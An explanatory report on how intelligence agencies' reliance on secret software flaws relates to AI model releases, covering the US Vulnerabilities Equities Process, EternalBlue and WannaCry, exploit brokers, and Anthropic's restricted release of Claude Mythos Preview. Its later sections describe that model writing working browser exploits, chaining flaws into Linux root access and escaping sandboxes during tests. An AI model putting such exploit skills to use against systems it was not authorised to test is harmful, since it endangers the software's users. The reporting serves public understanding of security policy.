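# How Intelligence Agencies' Reliance on Secret Software Flaws Affects the Release of AI Models

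## What are secret software flaws, and why do intelligence agencies want them?

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do what its maker did not intend. A flaw the maker does not know about has no fix, and security specialists call it a zero-day because the maker has had zero days to repair it. Intelligence agencies hunt for zero-days and buy them because each one can be a way into the computers, phones or routers that run the faulty program. They report some to the maker and keep others. A zero-day that a government keeps secret for its own use is a held flaw. According to Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, the United States was among the first governments to use this method and among its heaviest users.

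Finding such flaws has long taken rare skill. For *Crash (exploit) and burn*, a study for the Atlantic Council think tank on the trade in these flaws, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) asked security experts how many people worldwide could find a zero-day and write code to exploit it. They guessed thousands, with perhaps a few hundred who could learn to do it well. AI models now do this work too, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported a measurable change in the pace of both discovery and attack.

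Intelligence agencies therefore have a stake in whether companies release cyber-capable AI models, meaning models that can find serious vulnerabilities or write attack code with little human help. Releasing such a model may give agencies new flaws to use, but it also helps everyone else find and fix the flaws that agencies already hold. This gives agencies a motive, rooted in the life cycle of a single flaw, to influence which models the public gets, though a motive alone would not show that any agency had acted on it.

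### From coding mistake to installed patch

Suppose a firewall, the box that filters traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, has a login page that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the operating system without checking it. An attacker can type a string of characters that the operating system treats as a command, and the firewall will run it before anyone has logged in. This error, called command injection, is old and well understood. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, a review of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025, Google analysts Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) found it was still common in business appliances that face the web.

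A coding mistake can sit in a product for years without harming anyone. A researcher may eventually find it by reading through the code, which can take a long time because programs run from hundreds to millions of lines. The researcher can then tell the maker privately and allow time for a fix before publishing anything, which is called coordinated disclosure. The researcher can also keep quiet and turn the flaw into an exploit, which is working code or a method that uses a vulnerability to break in.

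Turning a flaw into an exploit often takes longer than finding the flaw. DeSombre Bernsen lists what a developer has to establish: whether the flaw does anything useful, whether the attack works reliably, whether it might alert the target, and how many versions of the product it works on. The maker may find and repair the flaw during this testing. For a widely used product, the whole effort can take six to eighteen months of full-time work. The imaginary firewall would take less time, since command injection often lets the attacker skip the harder parts. Phones take much more work because their makers have walled off parts of the system from one another. An attacker usually needs an exploit chain, which is a set of exploits that each break through one wall. Charrier and colleagues describe an attack on Android phones that combined a flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that displays web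 pages, a flaw in a software library for the phone's graphics chip, and a flaw in the driver that controls the chip. If a maker fixes any one of the flaws in a chain, the attacker must find a replacement.

The exploit only gives operators access to a system. They then install malware that collects data and receives instructions from their servers. Firewalls are good targets because most cannot run the monitoring software that companies put on laptops and servers. Just over half of the zero-day attacks that Google traced to state espionage groups in 2025 went through security appliances and similar equipment at the edge of a network.

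Each time someone uses a secret flaw, a defender may notice odd traffic, trace it and tell the software's maker, who then writes a patch. That can take a while. In the summer of 2025, criminals broke into companies through a flaw in Oracle's business software. Charrier and colleagues report that the attacks had begun by 9 August and that there was suspicious activity from 10 July. Oracle's patch came weeks after 9 August, and Google did not begin tracking the extortion emails that followed the attacks until late September.

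A patch protects only the customers who install it, and many are slow to do so, so a flaw can remain useful after it is patched. Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, contained 23 exploits arranged in five chains. Apple had patched all the flaws by the time Google saw the kit in use, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). Three separate groups still used it over ten months because it worked on phones with older versions of the operating system.

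AI is also shortening the earlier part of this timeline. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who knew only roughly what an unpublished flaw was about. The developer's AI agents found a way to exploit it well before the public patch.

### Why encryption pushed agencies towards devices

Signals intelligence is spying by intercepting communications or by taking data from computers and networks. Interception is the older method, in which an agency taps a cable or radio link, then copies and reads what passes through it. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and in end-to-end encrypted messaging the keys stay on the two phones. A tap then still reveals who contacted whom and when, but not what they wrote.

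The phone, however, has to show its owner the message in plain text. Someone who controls the phone can read each message before the phone encrypts it or after it decrypts it, however strong the encryption is. Governments have therefore turned increasingly to hacking tools when encryption keeps them out of a suspect's phone or computer (Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*).

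A secret flaw can also give an agency things that a tap cannot, such as files their owner never sent to anyone, years of old messages, passwords to other systems, or a live microphone. It can provide lasting access to a network and the power to disrupt that network later. The drawback is that a break-in runs code on the target's machine, where an investigator may find it, whereas a cable tap is passive and the people at either end have no way to notice it. An agency that uses a good exploit too freely is therefore likely to lose it.

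### The NSA's two duties

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the main American signals intelligence agency, and it also has a duty to defend. In its mission statement, the NSA groups signals intelligence and cybersecurity together as cryptology. It already paired the two roles in 2004, when it described intelligence as giving the country an advantage over its adversaries and "information assurance" as keeping others from gaining one over the country. The NSA defines its defensive duty as protecting national security systems, with a focus on the companies that supply the military, so the duty does not cover every American computer.

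Suppose an NSA researcher finds the flaw in the imaginary firewall, and the maker's customers include a foreign ministry and an American company that builds parts for fighter jets. The agency wants to read the ministry's files, but it also has a duty to keep foreign spies away from the jet designs. Both customers use the same product and get the same patch, so the agency has no easy way to protect the company without also protecting the ministry. If it reports the flaw, it loses its way into the ministry. If it keeps the flaw secret, any other intelligence service that finds it can use it against the company.

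The US government settles such conflicts case by case through its internal Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The best-known example of the danger of keeping too many flaws secret is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows that leaked in 2017 and then helped spread ransomware around the world. Healey and Daniel write, though, that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous.

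### Where agencies get their flaws

Agencies employ their own researchers, and DeSombre Bernsen rates the American government's in-house capabilities as highly sophisticated, but the government buys more and more from outside. Large defence contractors such as RTX and L3Harris compete for the contracts and pass much of the work to small specialist firms, some of which hire researchers from several countries. Some agencies buy single exploits, while others pay a flat yearly fee for everything a firm finds. DeSombre Bernsen thinks the United States probably also gets tools from its partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but she infers this from how closely the five work together.

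A researcher who knows nobody in government has trouble finding a buyer and will "probably want to find a middleman", as DeSombre Bernsen said on a Lawfare podcast. These brokers sell to other brokers, and each adds a margin. A former official of the White House cyber office told her that an uninformed researcher might sell a good flaw for $100,000 and that the final customer might pay between $750,000 and $1 million. The buyer often cannot tell who found the flaw or who else has bought it, and someone else may find it independently, which is called rediscovery. She concludes that governments can almost never be sure a capability is theirs alone.

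Most of the public prices are offers that brokers have advertised. Fortune (2016) reported that the broker Zerodium had tripled its reward for a full break-in to an up-to-date iPhone that year, from $500,000 to $1.5 million. Three years later, Paganini (2019) found the same firm offering up to $2.5 million for a chain of flaws that breaks into an Android phone without any action by the victim, and $2 million for an iPhone equivalent. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* says that by 2024 Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, listed $5 million to $7 million for such an iPhone chain, and that flaws in firewalls and similar devices fetch far less. Security Affairs' *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* reports that the Russian broker Operation Zero has offered up to $20 million for phone exploits. Advertised prices have clearly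 risen, but the exact increase is uncertain because the offers come from different brokers and are for different goods, and an advertised maximum may be partly publicity.

One criminal case gives a price from an actual sale. Peter Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency and later joined a firm that became part of Trenchant, L3Harris's exploit unit (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). Over three years, he stole eight exploit components that the company meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies. He sold them for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency to a Russian broker, which Uren identifies as Operation Zero. That averages at most $500,000 each, compared with the $20 million the same broker had advertised, though Williams sold components, not finished chains. The Department of Justice's *Former General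 Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the contractor's loss at $35 million. The US Treasury has since sanctioned the broker, CyberScoop reports.

Coruna, the iPhone kit, may be another leaked American tool, but the evidence is weaker. Researchers said only that it may have begun as a US-built capability, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, cites a TechCrunch report in which two anonymous former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had built at least part of it. Whether Williams sold it is conjecture, since the Department of Justice does not name any of the eight components in its account of the case.

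### Police and bought exploits

Police forces depend on this market more than the big intelligence agencies do, because few of them can devote a year of expert labour to one phone model for lawful hacking, which means breaking into devices under legal authority. According to DeSombre Bernsen, vendors offer less sophisticated government customers a complete service that bundles the exploits with the spyware and includes maintenance for a set period. Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, is the best-known example. When a patch breaks the service, the customer waits for the vendor to find another way in.

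This business now appears to be large. Charrier and colleagues at Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, and for the first time they traced more of them to commercial spyware vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. According to SecurityWeek, Google attributed 42 of the flaws, including 15 to spyware vendors and 12 to state groups, plus three probable cases for each. The gap is small, and the count covers only flaws that somebody detected and made public, so it misses the best-hidden operations. The vendors' customers are also largely governments, so the figures don't cleanly separate private hacking from state hacking.

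A shortage of usable flaws would soon hurt these buyers. According to Ofonagoro, the cryptographer Matthew Green argues that AI could cause one if software companies use it to find and patch flaws before anyone can sell them.

### Flaws in code and flaws in mathematics

The firewall's mistake is in its code, whereas a cryptographic weakness is in the mathematics of an encryption method and remains even if every programmer implements the method perfectly. People confuse the two because encryption software also has ordinary bugs. For example, Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, let attackers read pieces of a server's memory even though the underlying mathematics was sound, and a corrected version of the library fixed it.

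A serious cryptographic weakness would be worth more to a signals intelligence agency than most code flaws, because the agency could again read the traffic it intercepts from cables. It would not have to touch anyone's device, so it would leave no evidence there for an investigator to find. It could also read messages it recorded years ago but could not decrypt, across every product that uses the affected encryption method. Repair is much slower, because one company can patch a firewall, but replacing an encryption method requires changes by standards bodies, software makers and hardware makers. Old recordings stay readable even after the method is replaced. The conflict between the NSA's duties is greater too, since American agencies and their suppliers rely on many of the same published methods as everyone else.

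AI companies now also do research in this area. According to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026), news reports in early December 2026 said the NSA had asked American AI firms to pause or narrow their work on cryptography, and the agency did not say whether it had. Such a request, if the NSA made it, would concern the mathematics of encryption and would not by itself show that the agency had tried to protect the software flaws it keeps secret.

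## How does the US government decide whether to keep or report a flaw?

The US government decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which agencies that break into computers and agencies that protect them debate each flaw and vote if they cannot agree. "Equities" is the official term for what an agency stands to gain or lose. Under the current charter, which the White House published in November 2017, the government is expected to report a flaw to the software's maker unless an agency can make the case for keeping it secret.

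### Who decides

An Equities Review Board makes the decisions. It meets once a month, or sooner if a flaw is urgent, and the charter gives seats to ten departments and agencies. The Defense Department's representatives include the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm. The CIA and the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, can also make use of flaws. Homeland Security, Energy, Treasury and Commerce mainly protect networks and industries that a flaw could endanger. The remaining seats belong to the State Department, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the spy agencies. Some members have reasons both to use flaws and to fix them. Homeland Security contains the Secret Service, which investigates crimes, and the NSA also does defensive work.

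An official on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, directs the process. The NSA probably submits the most flaws, and it is also the secretariat, so its staff receive the submissions, circulate them and keep the records. This role gives it no extra vote. Software makers and the public have no seat. The journalist Kim Zetter reports in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that civil liberties groups objected to this when an earlier version of the charter became public.

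### One flaw, from submission to decision

A foreign ministry and an American maker of fighter-jet parts both use the imaginary firewall with the faulty login page. An NSA researcher finds the flaw. The flaw qualifies for review because it is new and not publicly known, so the NSA sends the secretariat a description, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to keep the flaw secret.

The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, so they hear about the case by Tuesday. They then have five business days to say whether they have a stake and whether they agree. Homeland Security objects because hospitals and power companies use the same firewall. Experts from the agencies in dispute then have seven business days to look for a compromise. If they don't find one, the case goes to the board on the Thursday of the third week.

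The criteria that board members should weigh have been public since 2014, when Michael Daniel, then President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, listed nine questions in *Heartbleed* that he wanted answered before any agency withheld a flaw (Daniel, 2014). Some of the questions are about exposure: how widely critical infrastructure and the economy use the product, how much harm a hostile state or criminal group could do, and whether the government would notice if somebody else were already exploiting the flaw. For the firewall, Homeland Security would stress that the product is common and that an attack needs no password. Other questions are about need, so the NSA would have to explain how badly it wants the ministry's files and whether it could get them another way. Daniel also asked how likely it was that someone else would find the flaw. That weakens the NSA's case here, because command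 injection is a well-known kind of mistake that many people look for.

The 2017 charter sorts such considerations under four headings: defence, intelligence and law enforcement, relations with industry, and relations with other countries, but it has no formula for combining them. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zetter that no reliable formula exists. She said even Microsoft struggles to judge how dangerous many of its own flaws are, because resellers build its code into medical devices and banking machines that the company cannot count.

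The board can also choose something between secrecy and disclosure. According to Zetter, it can restrict how the government uses a flaw, warn only selected organisations, or inform the maker by "indirect means", a term the charter doesn't explain. With the firewall, the board might quietly advise defence suppliers to block outside access to the login page while letting the NSA keep reading the ministry's files. But the more companies it advised, the more likely someone would be to work out why.

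If the members still disagree, they vote. An agency on the losing side can contest the result, which sends the dispute to the NSC. If the board votes to disclose, the NSA has seven business days to tell the firewall's maker. Otherwise, the board reviews the flaw every year until it votes to disclose, the maker happens to fix it, or the flaw becomes public. If an agency learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw, it must alert the secretariat, and the members then have one business day to decide whether to disclose.

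That rule only works if someone notices the attack. Since few firewalls can run monitoring software, a foreign service could be inside the jet-parts company's network for a long time before the one-day period began.

### How a secret procedure became public

The government wrote its first VEP charter in 2010 and kept even the existence of the process classified. For several years, the agencies did not follow the charter. Daniel told Zetter that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and that it did so internally without bringing them to the NSC. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, a 2016 study by Jason Healey and his graduate students at Columbia University, reports that Obama made disclosure the default in January 2014, after the Snowden leaks. Any agency that wanted to keep a zero-day now had to argue for it.

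The public learned of all this because of Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that researchers revealed in April 2014. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known of the flaw for at least two years and had used it to collect intelligence. ODNI denied the report. To show that the government would have reported such a serious flaw, it disclosed the existence of a formal review process that leaned towards disclosure. Daniel repeated the denial in his statement on 28 April. Heartbleed is weak evidence that the NSA hoarded a dangerous flaw, because Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and the denials were official and unusually specific. The episode does suggest that outsiders could check very little, since nobody without a security clearance had known that the review process existed.

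Daniel wrote that reporting a flaw was in the national interest in most cases and that a "huge stockpile" of flaws would leave Americans unprotected, but he wanted the government to keep the option of withholding some for a limited time. He also said the administration had "re-invigorated" the policy that spring, but did not mention that most agencies had ignored it until then.

A lawsuit made the 2010 charter public in 2016. The Trump administration published a revised charter the next year, after leaks of American hacking tools had led to attacks around the world. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the release came amid growing concern about the hoarding of flaws. The 2010 charter had put the government's interests first. Under the revised charter, officials are to give priority to the public's interest and the security of critical systems unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding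 interest" in using the flaw, though they still decide among themselves what counts as overriding.

### EternalBlue

The leaked tools that caused most of the concern included EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows' network file-sharing service. An attacker who could connect to that service could take over the computer without a password or any action by its user.

Former NSA employees anonymously described the history of EternalBlue, one of the agency's hacking tools, in *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a May 2017 Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald. The agency had used the tool for more than five years, and one of them compared it to "fishing with dynamite". Early versions tended to crash the target's computer, so a senior supervisor had to approve each target. The staff knew how dangerous the tool was, and some officials discussed whether to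 tell Microsoft. One former employee said that a target who discovered the exploit and used it in return could have endangered the entire Defense Department.

The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, so it began no later than early 2012. According to Daniel, the NSA was then the only agency reviewing flaws, so it almost certainly made the first decision to keep this one on its own. It is not publicly known whether the full board reviewed the flaw after 2014. EternalBlue is therefore a clear example of an agency keeping a flaw too long, but much weaker evidence of how well the current process works.

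In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The first batch attacked firewalls and similar equipment from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet, and Healey concluded that the NSA "almost certainly should have disclosed" those flaws under the government's own policy. A former senior official told the Post that the exploits had lost much of their intelligence value by then, so the administration had the NSA alert the makers. How the group got the tools is unclear. Former officials said the tools were identical to ones that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had taken home, and the government charged Martin with stealing government property.

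The NSA told Microsoft about the Windows flaw only after it learned that someone had stolen EternalBlue. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, according to *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, a blog post by its president, Brad Smith. On 14 April, the Shadow Brokers published nearly 300 megabytes of files, including ready-made Windows exploits and a program for launching them, according to a report quoted by Snopes (2017). Even a beginner could use the flaw with these tools, whereas a description alone would have left attackers to write their own exploit.

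On 12 May, criminals released WannaCry, ransomware that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment for the key. They had combined it with EternalBlue so that it spread from one machine to the next by itself. Fortune (2017) reported that it reached at least 150 countries and, in a second article, that it locked more than 200,000 computers. Victims included British hospitals, Russia's Interior Ministry and Brazilian tax offices. The patch had been available for two months, but many owners had not installed it, and Microsoft had to give extra help to customers whose versions of Windows it no longer supported.

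NotPetya followed on 27 June and did far more damage. The White House later blamed the Russian military and put the cost at billions of dollars across Europe, Asia and the Americas. The trade site NetSec.news gives a commonly repeated estimate of more than $10 billion. Some individual losses are better documented. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reported that the shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, and that the security firm ESET placed 80 percent of the damage in Ukraine. The Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* put the combined losses of a Pennsylvania hospital group, the FedEx subsidiary TNT Express and a large American drug company at nearly $1 billion.

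The NSA's decision does not account for the whole sum. NotPetya also carried Mimikatz, a tool that reads passwords out of a computer's memory. Once the malware was on one unpatched machine, it could use the passwords it found there to log in to others, including patched ones, according to the IT services site Smarter MSP. Russia chose to launch the attack, and by then the patch had been available for fifteen weeks.

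Earlier disclosure would probably still have greatly reduced the damage. If Microsoft had fixed the flaw in 2012, owners would have had five years to update or replace their computers before criminals used it. The outcome could also have been much worse. Critics asked the Post what would have happened if the Shadow Brokers had published the exploits in 2014, or before Microsoft had a patch.

### The case for keeping some flaws, and the replies

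Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, defended the agency in the same Post report. He said that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament" and that it was "nonsense" to think all would be well if the NSA did so. WannaCry may make the case for keeping some flaws look weaker than it is. If no hostile group would ever have found a particular flaw, reporting it protects nobody and deprives the government of a source of intelligence. Daniel said that the government might use such a source, for example, to learn of a terrorist attack in advance or to discover more dangerous flaws that adversaries were already using. Rob Joyce, who held Daniel's old post when the 2017 charter came out, made a similar case. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes him on using flaws against "extremely capable actors" whom nobody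 might otherwise detect.

Others thought the government was already disclosing too readily. Fortune (2016) quoted an essay whose writers complained that American hackers faced more scrutiny than their rivals and that reformers wanted to add more. They argued that governments had to stockpile flaws because strong encryption was spreading.

Smith took the opposite view after WannaCry. He wrote that exploits in government hands had leaked "repeatedly" and compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He asked for an international rule requiring governments to report flaws to makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. Microsoft would benefit from such a rule through free bug reports and fewer break-ins to its products, but the leaks he pointed to were real.

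An older objection is that someone else may rediscover a flaw the government keeps secret. In August 2016, Common Dreams' *We Shouldn't Wait Another Fifteen Years for a Conversation About Government Hacking* responded to commentators such as Dave Aitel, who had played down this danger. Researchers outside government were known to find the same bugs as each other occasionally, and the article argued that there was no reason to expect government flaws to be exempt. Officials call a flaw NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", when they think only their own side can find or use it. EternalBlue shows how such a judgement can fail without any rediscovery, because nobody is known to have found the Windows flaw independently, but someone stole the finished tool. None of Daniel's nine questions covers how likely the government is to lose its own exploit.

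Much of the disagreement is about three quantities. Let V be the value of the intelligence a flaw will yield in the next year, beyond what the government could get by other means. Let p be the chance that a hostile group finds or steals the flaw in that year, and H the harm the group would then do. Keeping the flaw for another year makes sense only if V is larger than p × H. Suppose a flaw could cause $10 billion of damage and the yearly risk of losing it is 5 percent. The expected cost of keeping it is then $500 million a year, and the chance of losing it within five years is about 23 percent. These figures are invented, and the real ones are secret or unknown. Flaws in widely used products are the hardest case because V and H rise together. Samir Jain, a former White House cyber official, told the Post that such a flaw can open more targets and also do wider harm.

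By this reasoning, the EternalBlue record supports Smith's complaint better than his remedy. The staff understood that H was enormous, and V seems to have been very large too. They apparently got p wrong, since the NSA could not keep its tools safe. That is a reason to hold the most destructive flaws for much shorter periods and to guard them better, and even former NSA director Keith Alexander agreed on the need for better guarding. It does not show that an agency should report a flaw in, say, an obscure radio that only one foreign army uses.

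### What the published numbers reveal

For years, officials answered the charge that the government hoarded flaws by citing the share it reported. Alexander said the government reported about 90 percent of the flaws it discovered. His successor, Michael Rogers, put the figure at 91 percent, according to Schneier's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*. When the NSA published the 91 percent figure in 2015, it counted only flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States.

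The percentage also gives every flaw equal weight. An agency that finds 100 flaws in a year might report 90 that would let someone crash a little-used program and keep ten that would let it break into every current phone and server. Its disclosure rate would be 90%, the same as that of a more cautious agency whose ten unreported flaws were all in obsolete military equipment.

ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* has the latest published figure, which is that the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions, and ten were flaws on which the board had reopened a decision from an earlier year. The appendix does not include how many flaws the board reviewed or kept, so the percentage disclosed cannot be calculated from it.

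Without those, the count fits very different stockpiles. The board kept about three new flaws if the 29 new disclosures were 90 percent of the new flaws it considered, and 29 if they were half. Kept flaws also accumulate from year to year. A 2017 RAND study, which Zetter cites, looked at a set of flaws that a private seller had supplied to the US government and found that they generally lasted seven years or more before somebody reported them or the software's maker removed them by accident. If each flaw lasted seven years, keeping three a year would produce a stockpile of about 20, and keeping 29 a year would produce one of about 200.

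The ten reopened cases are the most informative part of the document because they confirm that agencies had been holding at least ten flaws from earlier years. Moussouris inferred that at each previous review the board must have decided that the risk had not grown enough to stop using them. The board's reasons for changing its mind in 2023 are secret. Other hackers may have found the same flaws, in which case the number would be rare evidence of how often flaws are rediscovered. It is equally possible that the flaws had stopped being useful.

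ODNI could not say how many of the 39 flaws software makers later fixed, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. This gap is surprising in a process whose stated aim is to get flaws fixed. It matters because, in the EternalBlue case, most of the harm came after Microsoft had its patch ready.

### Flaws that never reach the board

Zetter describes two exemptions from the review, one for flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement and one for flaws that a foreign government shares under a memorandum of understanding. The board does not vote on these flaws, but agencies must still report them to its chair and tell the other members how many they have excluded.

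The exemption for purchases is hard to defend on security grounds. A seller asks for a non-disclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers, so someone outside the government already has the flaw and others may soon buy it. By Daniel's own test, that is a reason to disclose. The practical argument for the exemption is that brokers would stop selling to the United States if every purchase led to a patch. That is probably true, and it means the exemption protects the supply of exploits but leaves the software's users exposed. The exemption for partner states is easier to justify, because an ally that lost its sources through American disclosures would soon stop sharing.

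An agency can also buy access to a device without learning which flaw makes it possible. In 2016, the FBI paid an outside party to open the iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Healey argued that the FBI should have told Apple about the flaw. The FBI replied that it had bought only the use of the method, without the technical details, and so had nothing to submit for review. This is probably not rare, since vendors sell many police forces a complete service without revealing the exploits it uses.

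The whole process is also set by policy, which a president can rewrite. Congress has legislated only on reporting, not on how the board should decide. The statute, published on GovInfo, requires the Director of National Intelligence to send the congressional intelligence committees a classified report each year with the number of flaws submitted and the number disclosed. It also requires agencies to tell the committees about certain changes to the process. The report is supposed to have a public appendix for every year since 2018, but when Zetter wrote in early 2025, ODNI had released only the one for 2023. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, the Oregon Democrat who published that appendix, told her that the public still could not know how often the offensive agencies outvoted the defensive ones.

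Healey told her that an administration keen on hacking could easily reverse the presumption, so that agencies kept a flaw unless someone gave a reason to report it. He was predicting what the second Trump administration, which had promised more offensive operations, might do, and did not say it had made the change. By September 2026, Healey and Daniel had joined calls for a different process because they expected AI to soon find more flaws than the existing one could handle.

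### When a company's AI finds the flaw

The VEP applies to government agencies that know of a flaw, not to private companies. Suppose an AI company's model, rather than an NSA researcher, finds the faulty login page on the imaginary firewall. The company can report the flaw to the firewall's maker the same day, without telling the government or waiting for the board. If the NSA already held the flaw, perhaps after winning a vote to keep it secret, it could no longer use it against customers who had installed the patch, and the company would not know that it had ended an operation.

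The VEP also doesn't oblige the company to report the flaw to anyone. The company's response depends largely on its own policy. Anthropic's policy for flaws it finds with its Claude models, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, covers open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and closed products where Anthropic has permission to look for flaws. It would cover a commercial firewall only if Anthropic had that permission. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis writes in its 2026 commentary *What's the Best Way to Defend Against AI Hacking* that Anthropic is in practice "behaving like a regulator", because it sets the terms on which others learn of the flaws its Mythos model finds. China, by contrast, requires software makers to report flaws to the state.

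The position changes when the government is involved in the search. According to Zetter, the board reviews flaws that contractors find while working for the government, so it would review those found by an AI company hired to look for them. It should also review flaws that NSA staff find by running a company's model themselves, and CEPA notes reports that the agency uses Mythos. It is less clear whether the board would review a flaw that a company simply tells an agency about. The flaw would be new and not publicly known, which favors a review, but the agency might claim the exemption if the two sides had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Even if the board voted to keep the flaw secret, the decision would bind only the agencies, and the company could still tell the software's maker.

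Outsiders often cannot tell which of these situations applies. In December 2026, American officials said that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in some widely used encryption. Christopher Soghoian pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that only people with access to classified information could say whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses.

An agency that wants to protect a held flaw from an AI company therefore has no formal procedure for doing so. It could ask the company to stay quiet about the firewall, but the request would reveal that the flaw exists and that the agency cares about it. Asking the company to limit who can use the model would reveal much less and cover every held flaw at once. This reasoning is based only on incentives and does not show that any agency has made such a request for that reason.

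## Which AI models have developers held back, and for what reasons?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI kept the full hacking ability of their strongest models from the public and gave it only to organisations and people they had vetted, a practice called restricted release. The companies say that attackers would otherwise gain too much, that defenders needed time and that safeguards against misuse were not ready. Neither company, when announcing these limits, cited an intelligence agency's interest in secret flaws as a reason.

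### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a general-purpose language model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time the company had published a system card for a model it was not selling commercially.

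*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compares the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages, and the team asked it to turn them into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway on 29 more attempts.

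Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already patched every flaw in the test, so the result does not mean the model found 181 ways to break into the browser. The team also used a copy of one part of the browser without its sandbox, which keeps a malicious page away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have to escape the sandbox too. Mythos Preview did this in at least one other case, when it combined four flaws in a browser and escaped two sandboxes.

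To look for new flaws, the team gave the model a program and its source code on a system with no internet connection and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely each was to contain a flaw. Many copies of the model then searched different files in parallel, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

One search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls. When two computers exchange data, the receiver tells the sender which range of numbered bytes has arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of that range but not the start, so an attacker could send a starting number far outside the valid range. The arithmetic then overflowed, and OpenBSD treated the number as both below one limit and above a higher one. It tried to write to an invalid memory address and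 crashed. A thousand runs of the search cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to exploit, so they did not rate it as critical.

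Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to write exploits than its ability to find bugs. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call its skill at writing exploits one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted its release. They were most concerned that it could join partial exploits into a complete attack. In one case, it used known Linux flaws to build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. This took less than a day and cost under $2,000, whereas a skilled researcher has typically needed days or weeks for each flaw. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning.

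Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do any of this. Carlini and colleagues think the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. If so, any company that builds a much better programming model is likely to face the same decision about release.

### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic shared the model with eleven outside launch partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, and the firewall makers Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model to search their own products and open-source code for flaws and to test their own defences. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. After that, it charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a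 token is a word or part of a word).

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

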